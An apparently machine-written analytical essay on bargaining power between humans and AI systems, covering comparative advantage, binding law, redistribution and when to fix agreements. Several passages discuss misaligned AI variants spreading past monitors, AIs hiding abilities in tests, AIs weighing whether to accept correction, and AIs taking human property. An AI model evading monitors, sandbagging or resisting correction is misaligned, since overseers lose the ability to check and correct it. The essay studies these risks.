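So far, the model has treated people as one party. Suppose instead that two identical groups of engineers can maintain the AI side's data centres, and that the AI side would pay up to 60 for the work. Each group had 25 before AI and would have 10 without the job. If one group asks for 30, the other can ask for 29 and get the job, and they keep undercutting each other until the price is 10. Mohseni proves that this happens no matter how much the AI side depends on the work. If one group would have 10 without the job and the other 14, the winner would get at most 14, which is still less than it had before AI.

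People therefore need a chokepoint like ASML's. The engineers could create one by forming a union that included both groups. But the leverage belongs to whoever controls the chokepoint. In Mohseni's example, 5 per cent of the population controls the computing supply chain. This group stays better off than before AI until independence passes 0.92, even if the AI side is indifferent. At an independence of 0.5, the rest of the population needs an alignment of 0.81.

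The size of this gap comes from also assuming that the rest of the population have less bargaining weight than the elite and lose more in a conflict. If they matched the elite on both, they would need no alignment at 0.5. The example shows how average income could hide a loss for most people, but not how large the loss would be.

Competition between AIs can help people. If several AIs want to work with the same population, and the population can choose only one, they bid its share up to $1-\theta$, which is everything its cooperation is worth. This share is 40 per cent of the resources when independence ($\theta$) is 0.6, but only 10 per cent when it is 0.9. AIs that are copies of one model, or that one company runs, may not bid against each other.

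Competition between AIs can also weaken alignment. An AI that leaves people a quarter of its resources has less to grow with than one that keeps everything. Mohseni assumes that AI variants spread in proportion to what they keep, so misaligned variants spread unless the expected penalty is at least as large as the share that aligned ones leave to people. If monitors catch half of the misaligned variants and take 40 per cent of their resources, the expected penalty is 20 per cent, which is less than the 25 per cent that aligned variants give up, so the misaligned variants still spread.

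If the monitors are AI systems, monitoring weakens as misaligned variants spread. Suppose monitors would catch 80 per cent of offenders if all the other AIs were aligned, and would take half the resources of each one they catch. Misaligned variants then die out if they start with less than 37.5 per cent of the AI population's resources, and take over if they start with more.

People also can't rely on one well-aligned AI to look after them. When several AIs care about people, each would rather let another support them. An AI that gives little keeps more and grows, so the generous ones control less and less. Mohseni finds that people's share eventually falls to $x_h$ or below if any AI with resources is less aligned than an AI acting alone would need to be. Developers could prevent this by retiring variants that keep too much, which Mohseni counts as a penalty.

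### Comparative advantage

People might remain useful even if AI were better at everything. The economics writer Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, gives the example of a medical appointment worth $1,000 if an AI does it and $200 if a human doctor does. The computing power for the AI's appointment could instead do $2,000 worth of engineering. Using the AI for engineering and having the doctor see the patient produces the most value, $2,200 in total. The doctor has a comparative advantage in medicine because she gives up less by doing it than the AI would.

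This works because computing power is limited, and AI needs it while human doctors do not. Smith accepts that it would fail if people could easily turn more energy into more computing power. People need energy too, and AI's owners might bid the price up until others could not afford food. Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after motor vehicles arrived, but they lost the competition for city land and human care. Smith thinks the rising cost of chip factories may keep computing power scarce regardless of the energy supply. When he republished the essay in 2026, he stressed that he had said only that plentiful jobs were possible, and he favoured laws to stop data centres from using too much land and energy.

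Mohseni replies that comparative advantage shows only that people add something, and so that independence is below 1. For trade to leave them better off than before AI, they must add more than they need to maintain their earlier standard of living. In Smith's example, the doctor adds $200. If the AI side had enough computing power to do $200,000 of engineering, its independence of her would be about 0.999. Trade could then leave her better off only if she needed less than about a thousandth of the resources, which would require $s$ to be about 1,000.

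Smith expects the price of human work to rise as AI makes society richer, and imagines people paying $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. If the doctor's contribution grew as fast as the AI side's output, independence would stop rising. Comparative advantage can therefore protect people if their work keeps its value relative to AI's, or if they need fewer and fewer resources, but it does not by itself ensure either.

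Mohseni's result about undercutting assumes one buyer and several sellers, whereas most labour markets have many of both. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, considers a competitive market, in which a worker earns what one more worker would add to output. AI that can do every job works like a huge increase in the number of workers. Suppose output is proportional to

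$$L^{0.6} K^{0.3} W^{0.1},$$

where $L$ is labour, $K$ is capital and $W$ is land. If labour grows a hundredfold and nothing else changes, wages fall by about 84 per cent. If capital grows a hundredfold too, they still fall by about 37 per cent, because land is fixed. Technology would have to become nearly 1.6 times as productive to make up for this.

Barnett thinks technological progress may more than offset the downward pressure on wages for many years, but not after it approaches its physical limits. He guesses there is a one in three chance within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100, that wages will fall below what people need to survive. Even then, people could live on dividends, public benefits or charity.

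Salib and Goldstein also use comparative advantage to argue for trade with AI systems. They make an exception for systems that could reliably overpower humanity, which "may simply not need anything from humans". In Mohseni's model, such systems have an independence of 1.

Some unequal partnerships in nature have lasted. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, have lived inside cells for well over a billion years. But most of their genes have moved into the cell's nucleus, so the cell controls them. A single-celled organism called *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do one of their jobs. Mohseni concludes that the weaker partner survives either because the stronger one needs it or because the stronger one controls its reproduction, and people would be unlikely to want AI to control theirs.

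### Cheap to keep

AIs that do not need people might still leave them alone. Matthew Barnett defended this view in the discussion of *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), his essay in favour of legal rights for AI systems. A commenter had objected that AIs that cared nothing for people could extort everything people owned. The commenter argued that the AIs' demands would grow as war became less risky for them and people had less to offer, until the best deal people could get was a painless death.

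Barnett replied that harming people would become easier for AIs but also less useful. People today rarely see hunter-gatherers as an obstacle to their plans, because hunter-gatherers have so little influence. He thought that even if AIs did extort money from people, people would be no worse off than if AI had never existed, because AI would have created so much wealth. The precedent is discouraging, though, because farmers have taken most of the land that hunter-gatherers once used.

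Mohseni agrees that people would keep what they had before AI if the AI side could get everything it wanted without taking anything from them. In that case, $\delta$ would be zero. But an AI side with an open-ended goal could also use people's land and energy, and it could outbid them without violence. Growth makes people easier to support, but gives an indifferent AI side no reason to support them. At full independence, leaving people 1 per cent of the resources reduces its output by 1 per cent and brings it nothing in return.

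The objection is more convincing if the AI side cares a little about people. With capability at 10 and $s$ at 1,000, people would need a thousandth of the resources, and an alignment of about 0.03 would be enough. If $s$ and capability both rose from 10 to 100, the required alignment would stay at 0.73. Whether a little care is enough depends on whether people's needs shrink as fast as the AI side's use for resources grows. Technology can reduce the land and energy people need only up to a point.

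A goal that the AI side can fully satisfy would also help. If it had no use for more than half the resources, leaving people the other half would not set back its goal, and even slight concern for them would be enough. But if AIs that wanted more resources spread faster, an AI with a limited goal might lose its resources to them.

People may also want to be able to correct AI systems, which is harder for an AI to grant with little loss to itself. Even an AI with limited goals loses something if people can change what it does, and it loses more when their oversight works better. Suppose people put half the weight in their payoff on control, and the AI has so far achieved its goal completely. The AI then needs an alignment of at least 0.5 to accept oversight that would correct it half the time, and at least 0.67 to accept oversight that would always correct it.

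### Binding law

The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that it matters more for people and AIs to accept the same law than to share values. If the law protected property, people could live on income from what they own, even if nobody needed their work.

Mohseni replies that somebody has to enforce the law. If AI remains a tool, the owners' concern for everyone else takes the place of alignment in the model. If AI systems act on goals of their own, a court can protect people only while it can impose a large enough loss on those systems. At full independence, with $s$ at 4, the loss must exceed a quarter of what the systems could produce. Once people could no longer impose such a loss, a law could still protect them only if another AI enforced the law or the AI systems had a constraint built into them. Mohseni considers the constraint a form of alignment and says that the enforcing AI would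 have to care about people.

This reply treats the AI side as one party, which may be a mistake. AI systems with different goals might need courts to protect their property and contracts from one another, so they might keep laws that apply to everyone even if none of them cared about people. The commenter who challenged Barnett also objected that the AIs could all gain by agreeing to take people's property while still respecting each other's. Whether they did so might depend on how easily they could exclude people without making their own rights less secure, which Mohseni's model does not address.

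## When the models say humans should fix terms

AI systems that no longer needed people might still keep laws that protect people, but people would be safer if they fixed terms while they had leverage. The two models do not imply that people should simply sign as early as possible, because the mining companies whose concessions host countries later overturned had signed early, when the countries needed them most.

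### Signing, performance and the end of leverage

An agreement of this kind has three important dates: when the parties sign it, when the stronger side has to do what it promised, and when the weaker side's leverage ends. Leverage usually declines gradually, so its end here means the point after which the weaker side could not get similar terms by bargaining again.

| Agreement | Party at risk | When its leverage ends | When the other side performs |
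|---|---|---|---|
| Aruna sells Mohan her house for cash | Aruna | When she hands over the house | At the same moment |
| A country lets a foreign firm build a mine | The firm | Gradually, once it has built the mine | Every year the mine operates |
| An elite gives workers the vote | The workers | When the threat of revolution fades | At every later election |
| A company promises an AI system computing time for designing a drug | The AI system | When it hands over the design | Afterwards |

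In all four cases, the party at risk signs while it still has leverage. Only Aruna is safe, because she has her money by the time she gives up the house. The others depend on the stronger side to keep its promises after they lose their leverage, so they need some other way to enforce the deal.

Signing even earlier would not have helped the firm. If the two sides renegotiate every year while the country learns to run the mine, the firm's income falls just as far whether they signed one year before construction or ten. The firm would do better if the country met its obligations sooner, for instance by paying part of the construction cost during the work.

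A party must sign an agreement before its leverage ends, because afterwards it has nothing to offer in return for good terms. But it also needs the other side to carry out its side of the agreement while that leverage lasts, or something besides its own leverage to enforce the agreement.

### What to settle first

People should settle terms before they hand over anything they cannot take back. A government can cut off a data centre's electricity or refuse its next permit, but it cannot recall published copies of a model or remove what AI systems have learned from people's work.

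Suppose the AI side wants training data worth 40 to it and electricity worth 10 a year, and could build its own power plant within a year. People hand over the data in return for a promise of 20 next year. When the payment is due, the AI side can refuse to pay, lose one year's electricity and still be 10 better off. If people instead supply the electricity first and keep the data until they are paid, the AI side pays, because the data are worth 40 to it and cost only 20.

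Early transfers are also safer than promises of later ones. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares ways of sharing income when AI can do every essential task and nearly all income goes to the owners of machines. One is universal basic capital, which gives everybody a share of that ownership. Another is a tax on capital income that pays for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody.

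Suppose output grows from 100 a year to 1,000. A fixed basic income of 20 shrinks from a fifth of output to a fiftieth. If people own a fifth of the capital instead, their income grows to about 200. A 20 per cent tax on capital income could fund the same 200, but only if the payment keeps rising with that income. Growiec and colleagues suspect the tax would be harder to sustain. Capital would still belong to a few owners, who could move it abroad, understate its value, or lobby for the payments to grow more slowly.

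A simulation published in June also supports transferring ownership. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the Gini coefficient for wealth is about 0.63 without any policy, 0.58 under an income tax that funds a basic income, and about 0.15 under a wealth tax that the state collects partly in shares. Even a 1 per cent wealth tax lowers it to about 0.19.

The simulation exaggerates what a real wealth tax could do, because it lets the state take shares at book value without affecting their price. It does account for tax avoidance and for owners moving capital abroad. It also shows that a promise can fail even if nobody breaks it, since a state that promises a basic income but taxes income at only 15 per cent goes deeply into debt.

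Ownership protects people only if someone can enforce it. Growiec and colleagues include a scenario in which AI systems take all physical capital and ignore human property rights, which would make any redistribution policy irrelevant. Shares protect people better than promises do against a government that cuts benefits or an owner who avoids tax, but not against a party that can disregard the law.

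Mohseni recommends that people create devices that bind AI to future terms before they lose the ability to halt the transition to independent AI. If they wait, they will have to bargain for those devices on worse terms. Before the transition, the AI side would gain a great deal by accepting a device that persuaded people not to halt. Once it was fully independent, accepting the device would only reduce its output.

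Such a device would also have to hold against a party that might one day outthink its builders. Testing it would take time, which is another reason not to wait until humans have almost no leverage left.

### The case for waiting

People do not yet know what terms to ask for. *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, O'Keefe's legal report for the Center for the Governance of AI, separates three kinds of ignorance about a world with advanced AI. People may know the possible outcomes but not which will occur, as with a coin toss. They may not know the possible outcomes, as when rolling a die with an unknown number of sides. Or they may know what will happen but have no experience of it, like someone about to move to a country they have never visited. A contract can specify what each side must do for each outcome people foresee, but not in circumstances nobody has thought of.

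O'Keefe proposes signing early but postponing some decisions, and agreeing in advance on the standards for making them. The simplest tool is an option, such as paying 100 dollars for the right to buy a piece of land for 5,000 dollars within the next thirty days. The buyer can use the thirty days to learn more, but can only accept or decline the terms the two sides have already set.

A contract can also set a standard instead of a precise duty. A distributor may promise to use its "best efforts" to sell a brand of beer, and a court can later decide what that required. This works only if the court has something to measure the efforts against. A US court enforced a promise to market books with due professional skill, because the publishing industry had standards for it. Another court refused to enforce a promise between an author and a publisher to use their best efforts to agree on a new contract,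 because it had no objective way to judge those efforts. A promise that AI will "benefit humanity" could be unenforceable for the same reason, unless the parties also agree on how to measure the benefit.

The law sometimes releases a party when circumstances change dramatically, but rarely just because a deal has become more expensive. If war closes the Suez Canal, a shipowner who agreed to carry wheat from Texas to Iran still has to take it 13,000 miles round Africa instead of the expected 10,000. Treaty law has a similar rule about fundamental changes of circumstances, but according to a legal scholar whom O'Keefe cites, no country had ever used it successfully in court. People could not count on these doctrines to release them from poor terms.

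The parties can also agree to renegotiate if something unexpected happens, or to let an expert or arbitrator decide. Qatar's 1994 model oil agreement required both sides to negotiate an "equitable solution" if new laws changed the company's financial position. But in a 1982 dispute between Kuwait and an American oil company, an arbitration tribunal held that a duty to negotiate does not oblige the parties to agree.

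O'Keefe warns that renegotiation may go badly for a party whose bargaining position has worsened since it signed. He suggests making the stronger side pay heavily if the talks fail. In the mine example, this would work like a deposit that the firm keeps if talks break down, and someone would have to be able to collect the money.

These tools handle uncertainty about the world better than they handle a change in power. Each leaves a decision for later, and by then the AI side might be able to influence the court or arbitrator that makes it. O'Keefe acknowledges that lawyers did not design the tools for changes as radical as those advanced AI could bring. People could use them to postpone settling the details of an agreement, but if they also postponed settling their share, they would risk losing it.

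Terms that later look lopsided also invite renegotiation. O'Keefe quotes the lawyer Samuel Asante, who wrote in 1979 that colonial governments had given some companies terms so generous that they could "hardly survive the collapse of colonialism". People who used all their present leverage to get the largest possible share might therefore keep it for less time than a smaller one.

The condition for a self-enforcing agreement shows how this could happen. Suppose cooperation produces a gain of 10 a year for two sides to divide, the stronger side could gain 30 once by breaking the agreement, and it values next year's money at 0.9 of this year's. It will keep the agreement if its own gain is at least 3.33 a year. People can take 6, since that leaves it 4. But if the total gain drops to 8 and people still take 6, the stronger side gets only 2 and breaks the agreement. If people had asked for only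 4, it would still get 4 and would keep the agreement.

*Contracting around International Uncertainty* found, in a random sample of international agreements, that states used fixed durations more often when they faced greater uncertainty. A fixed term makes sense if both sides expect to be about equally strong when it ends. A party that expects to be weaker by then would be agreeing to renegotiate at a disadvantage.

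Some AI alignment researchers would postpone every lasting decision about the future. They argue that people should first remove the danger that AI will destroy humanity, and then take as long as they need to decide what kind of world they want. Moral views have improved over the centuries, and it would have been terrible if the Romans had made theirs permanent. The same could be true of decisions that people make permanent today.

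Under this plan, whoever removed the danger would probably need enormous power to do so. Everyone else would have to trust them to give it up later, which is the commitment problem again. Supporters of the plan reply that people careful enough to align AI would probably also want to hand the decision over to a fair process. That may be true of the people who start the project, but they could change their minds or lose control of it.

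Waiting to choose values is also different from waiting to divide power, because an agreement that kept power spread among several groups would leave more people able to revise their values later.

### The case for early deals

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that some worthwhile deals are possible only while nobody knows how things will turn out. It compares these deals to insurance, which a homeowner can buy before lightning strikes the house but not afterwards.

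Its main example is a deal between the United States and China shortly before an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. Each country controls 10 units of resources. Without a deal, each has an even chance of becoming dominant with 10,000 units or being left with 1.

They could agree to take 5,000 each. On average, the gamble would give each the same amount, but Forethought assumes that each country cares about how many times larger its resources become. Going from 1 unit to 100 is then as valuable as going from 100 to 10,000, so the gamble is worth only as much as a guaranteed 100 units. Each country would accept any share above 100, which leaves a surplus of 9,800.

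A country with a probability $p$ of winning values the gamble at $10^{4p}$ guaranteed units. As the odds become more uneven, the leading country demands more and the surplus shrinks.

| Leading country's chance of winning | Least it would accept | Least the other would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

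Both countries would accept an even split until one of them had about a 92 per cent chance of winning. Some deal remains possible after that, but at 99 per cent the leading country would insist on more than nine tenths of everything.

Forethought also argues that the surplus shrinks on average over time, even if the odds are as likely to become more balanced as more lopsided. Suppose one country has an 80 per cent chance of winning, and next year that chance is equally likely to be 70 or 90 per cent. The surplus is 8,409 today and will be either 9,353 or 6,016 next year, an average of 7,685.

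The leading country may still want to wait. If the two countries split today's surplus equally, it gets 5,789 units. If they wait a year and then split the surplus, it gets either 5,308 or 6,989, which it values the same as a guaranteed 6,091. But the other country values waiting at only 3,759, so waiting is worth 9,850 to the two combined, less than the 10,000 they could share today. Both would therefore do better if the weaker country gave up some of its share to get a deal now, with, say, 6,150 for the leader and 3,850 for itself.

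The argument depends heavily on how much the countries dislike risk. If a country cared only about its average result, the gamble would be worth 5,000.5 units to it, so it would gain nothing by accepting 5,000. A government determined to dominate the other might not want the deal either.

Overconfidence is less of a problem than it may seem. If each country believed it had a 70 per cent chance of winning, each would still accept 631 units. They would demand more than 10,000 between them only if both thought their chance was above about 92 per cent.

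People and AI systems are not in the same position as these two countries. AI companies come closer, since none can be sure which will end up ahead, and Forethought notes that the reasoning could apply to companies too. Ordinary people also face a risk they could insure against now, because they do not know whether AI will raise their wages or replace them. According to Growiec and colleagues, the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood see broad ownership of AI companies partly as insurance of this kind. The owners of AI companies have less reason to sell this insurance as replacement becomes more certain.

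Forethought doubts that the two countries could enforce their deal, because neither sanctions nor a bad reputation would deter a country that was confident it could take everything. A reader of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, Forethought's shorter version of the argument, objected that powerful parties have often broken their earlier agreements.

One remedy is for the two countries to grow at the same rate, with each ready to retaliate if the other moves ahead. This works only if each can see what the other is doing, no single violation is decisive, and both care enough about the future. The United States and the Soviet Union followed similar reasoning in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles so that both would remain vulnerable to retaliation. Forethought worries that a country could secretly develop the technology it needed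 to pull ahead.

The countries could also start with an agreement that covered only the next twenty years. The twelve countries that signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 provided for a possible review after thirty years, partly because they did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. But when the twenty years ended, a country that had become stronger could insist on a better deal. If both countries expected this, they might race to gain strength before then, and the agreement could collapse early.

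Forethought suggests that AI could enforce a deal between two countries. Each country could install AI systems that would damage its own capabilities if it broke the agreement, and let the other inspect them. Or they could jointly build an armed force controlled by AI systems that would act only to uphold the terms. Past governments could not have trusted such a force, because whoever captured it would have won everything. Forethought thinks that jointly designed AI systems might be easier to verify and harder to tamper with. It is more hopeful than not that enforcement is possible, but it accepts that officials might not trust untried methods.

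These suggestions assume that people can build AI enforcers that will follow their instructions even against a powerful opponent. They are more useful for agreements between countries than for agreements with AI systems, since people who could build such enforcers would already have solved much of the problem of controlling AI.

Two people making a private deal could put money they already have into escrow, but most of their future wealth might come from resources that nobody owns yet. Forethought doubts that courts in common-law countries would enforce a promise to hand over part of a windfall that may never arrive.

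Forethought worries most that people will make decisions they later regret. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for shares in state property. Many were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers cheaply, and a few insiders became very rich. Growiec and colleagues propose that nobody should be able to sell their universal basic capital, which would prevent such sales. Forethought suggests limiting how much of their future resources people can commit, perhaps to 10 per cent, and letting a wiser future judge cancel clearly mistaken deals.

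### Choosing among four dates

Waiting improves the terms people would ask for but reduces what they can get. The table uses invented numbers to show how the two effects might combine for people who could sign an agreement with the AI side at one of four dates.

| Date of signing | Share people can obtain | Quality of the terms | Share × quality | Chance that the AI side honours it | Expected value |
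|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.60 | 0.4 | 0.240 | 0.2 | 0.048 |
| In 5 years | 0.45 | 0.7 | 0.315 | 0.3 | 0.095 |
| In 10 years | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.270 | 0.6 | 0.162 |
| In 15 years | 0.15 | 1.0 | 0.150 | 0.8 | 0.120 |

Quality measures how well the terms suit the world people will face. If people signed an agreement now, they would get a large share, but of things they might not want. If they waited 15 years, the terms would cover exactly the right things, but their share would be small. If the AI side were certain to honour any agreement, the best time to sign would be in 5 years.

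The chance that the AI side honours the agreement rises over time because people have longer to build and test enforcement, and because terms that suit the circumstances give the AI side less reason to reopen them. When this chance is included, the best date to fix terms is in 10 years. The share people can obtain is then a third lower than in year 5, but the agreement is twice as likely to last.

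The result depends on how quickly enforcement improves. An agreement in year 10 is better than one in year 5 only if the AI side is at least 1.17 times as likely to honour the later agreement as the earlier one. Early work on enforcement can make it worthwhile to sign sooner. If it raised the chance that the AI side honours a year 5 agreement to 0.6, signing then would be worth 0.189, more than the 0.162 people would get by waiting.

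People might also fix their share in year 5 and use O'Keefe's tools to leave the details until year 10. If this worked perfectly, they would have a share of 0.45 on terms of quality 0.9, or 0.405 before allowing for the risk that the AI side breaks the deal. That would be better than waiting until year 10 to settle everything, if the AI side were more than 40 per cent likely to honour the deal. But if settling the details let the AI side reopen the division, people would be back to a share of 0.30.

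The table also assumes that people know how fast their leverage is declining. If it might instead disappear suddenly between years 5 and 10, leaving them with nothing if they had not signed, waiting would be worthwhile only if the chance of this was below about 42 per cent. People would therefore need some idea of when their leverage was likely to end.

### When leverage might end

Forecasters usually predict when AI will reach some level of ability, and their predictions differ by decades. O'Keefe cites a survey of AI researchers, reported in 2018 by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which the average respondent gave machines a 10 per cent chance of outperforming people at every task within nine years and a 50 per cent chance within 45. When Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2023, respondents gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047.

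Current forecasts are also far apart. In July 2026, the forecast on the forecasting website Metaculus was that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported a median of 2050 among its experts and 2047 among forecasters with especially good records, assuming that general AI arrives before 2100. Part of the difference comes from the institute's demanding definition of general AI, which requires AI to be better than nine tenths of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

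If leverage ended when general AI arrived, people who waited ten years to sign would probably be too late under the Metaculus forecast. Under the institute's forecast, they would probably still have leverage after fifteen years, so the same table could support opposite decisions about whether to wait.

But human leverage would not necessarily end when general AI arrived. An AI that could do all office work would still depend on people to mine metals, repair power lines and run chip factories, unless it also had enough robots. Growiec and colleagues mention that it may take longer to replace human hands than human brains. Their framework also allows for permanent leverage. If people remain necessary for some essential tasks, those tasks become scarce and valuable, and labour keeps a stable share of income in the long run.

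In the 2023 survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but they did not expect an even chance that machines could fully automate every occupation until 2116. If AI could do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupations would be left. The forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded, so such surveys are a weak guide to when leverage will end.

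Matthew Barnett forecasts wages, which are closer to what people's cooperation is worth. He guesses there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, which suggests people could wait a good while before fixing terms. But if the AI side's bargaining weight rises, people could end up worse off than before AI long before wages fall that far.

Mohseni recommends monitoring how much AI systems still depend on people for labour, chips and power, as well as what the systems can do. An AI may be able to hide its abilities in a test, but it would be much harder to hide mines, power stations and chip factories that ran without human workers. By measuring this dependence, people could not learn when their leverage would end, but they could see it declining while they still had time to fix terms.
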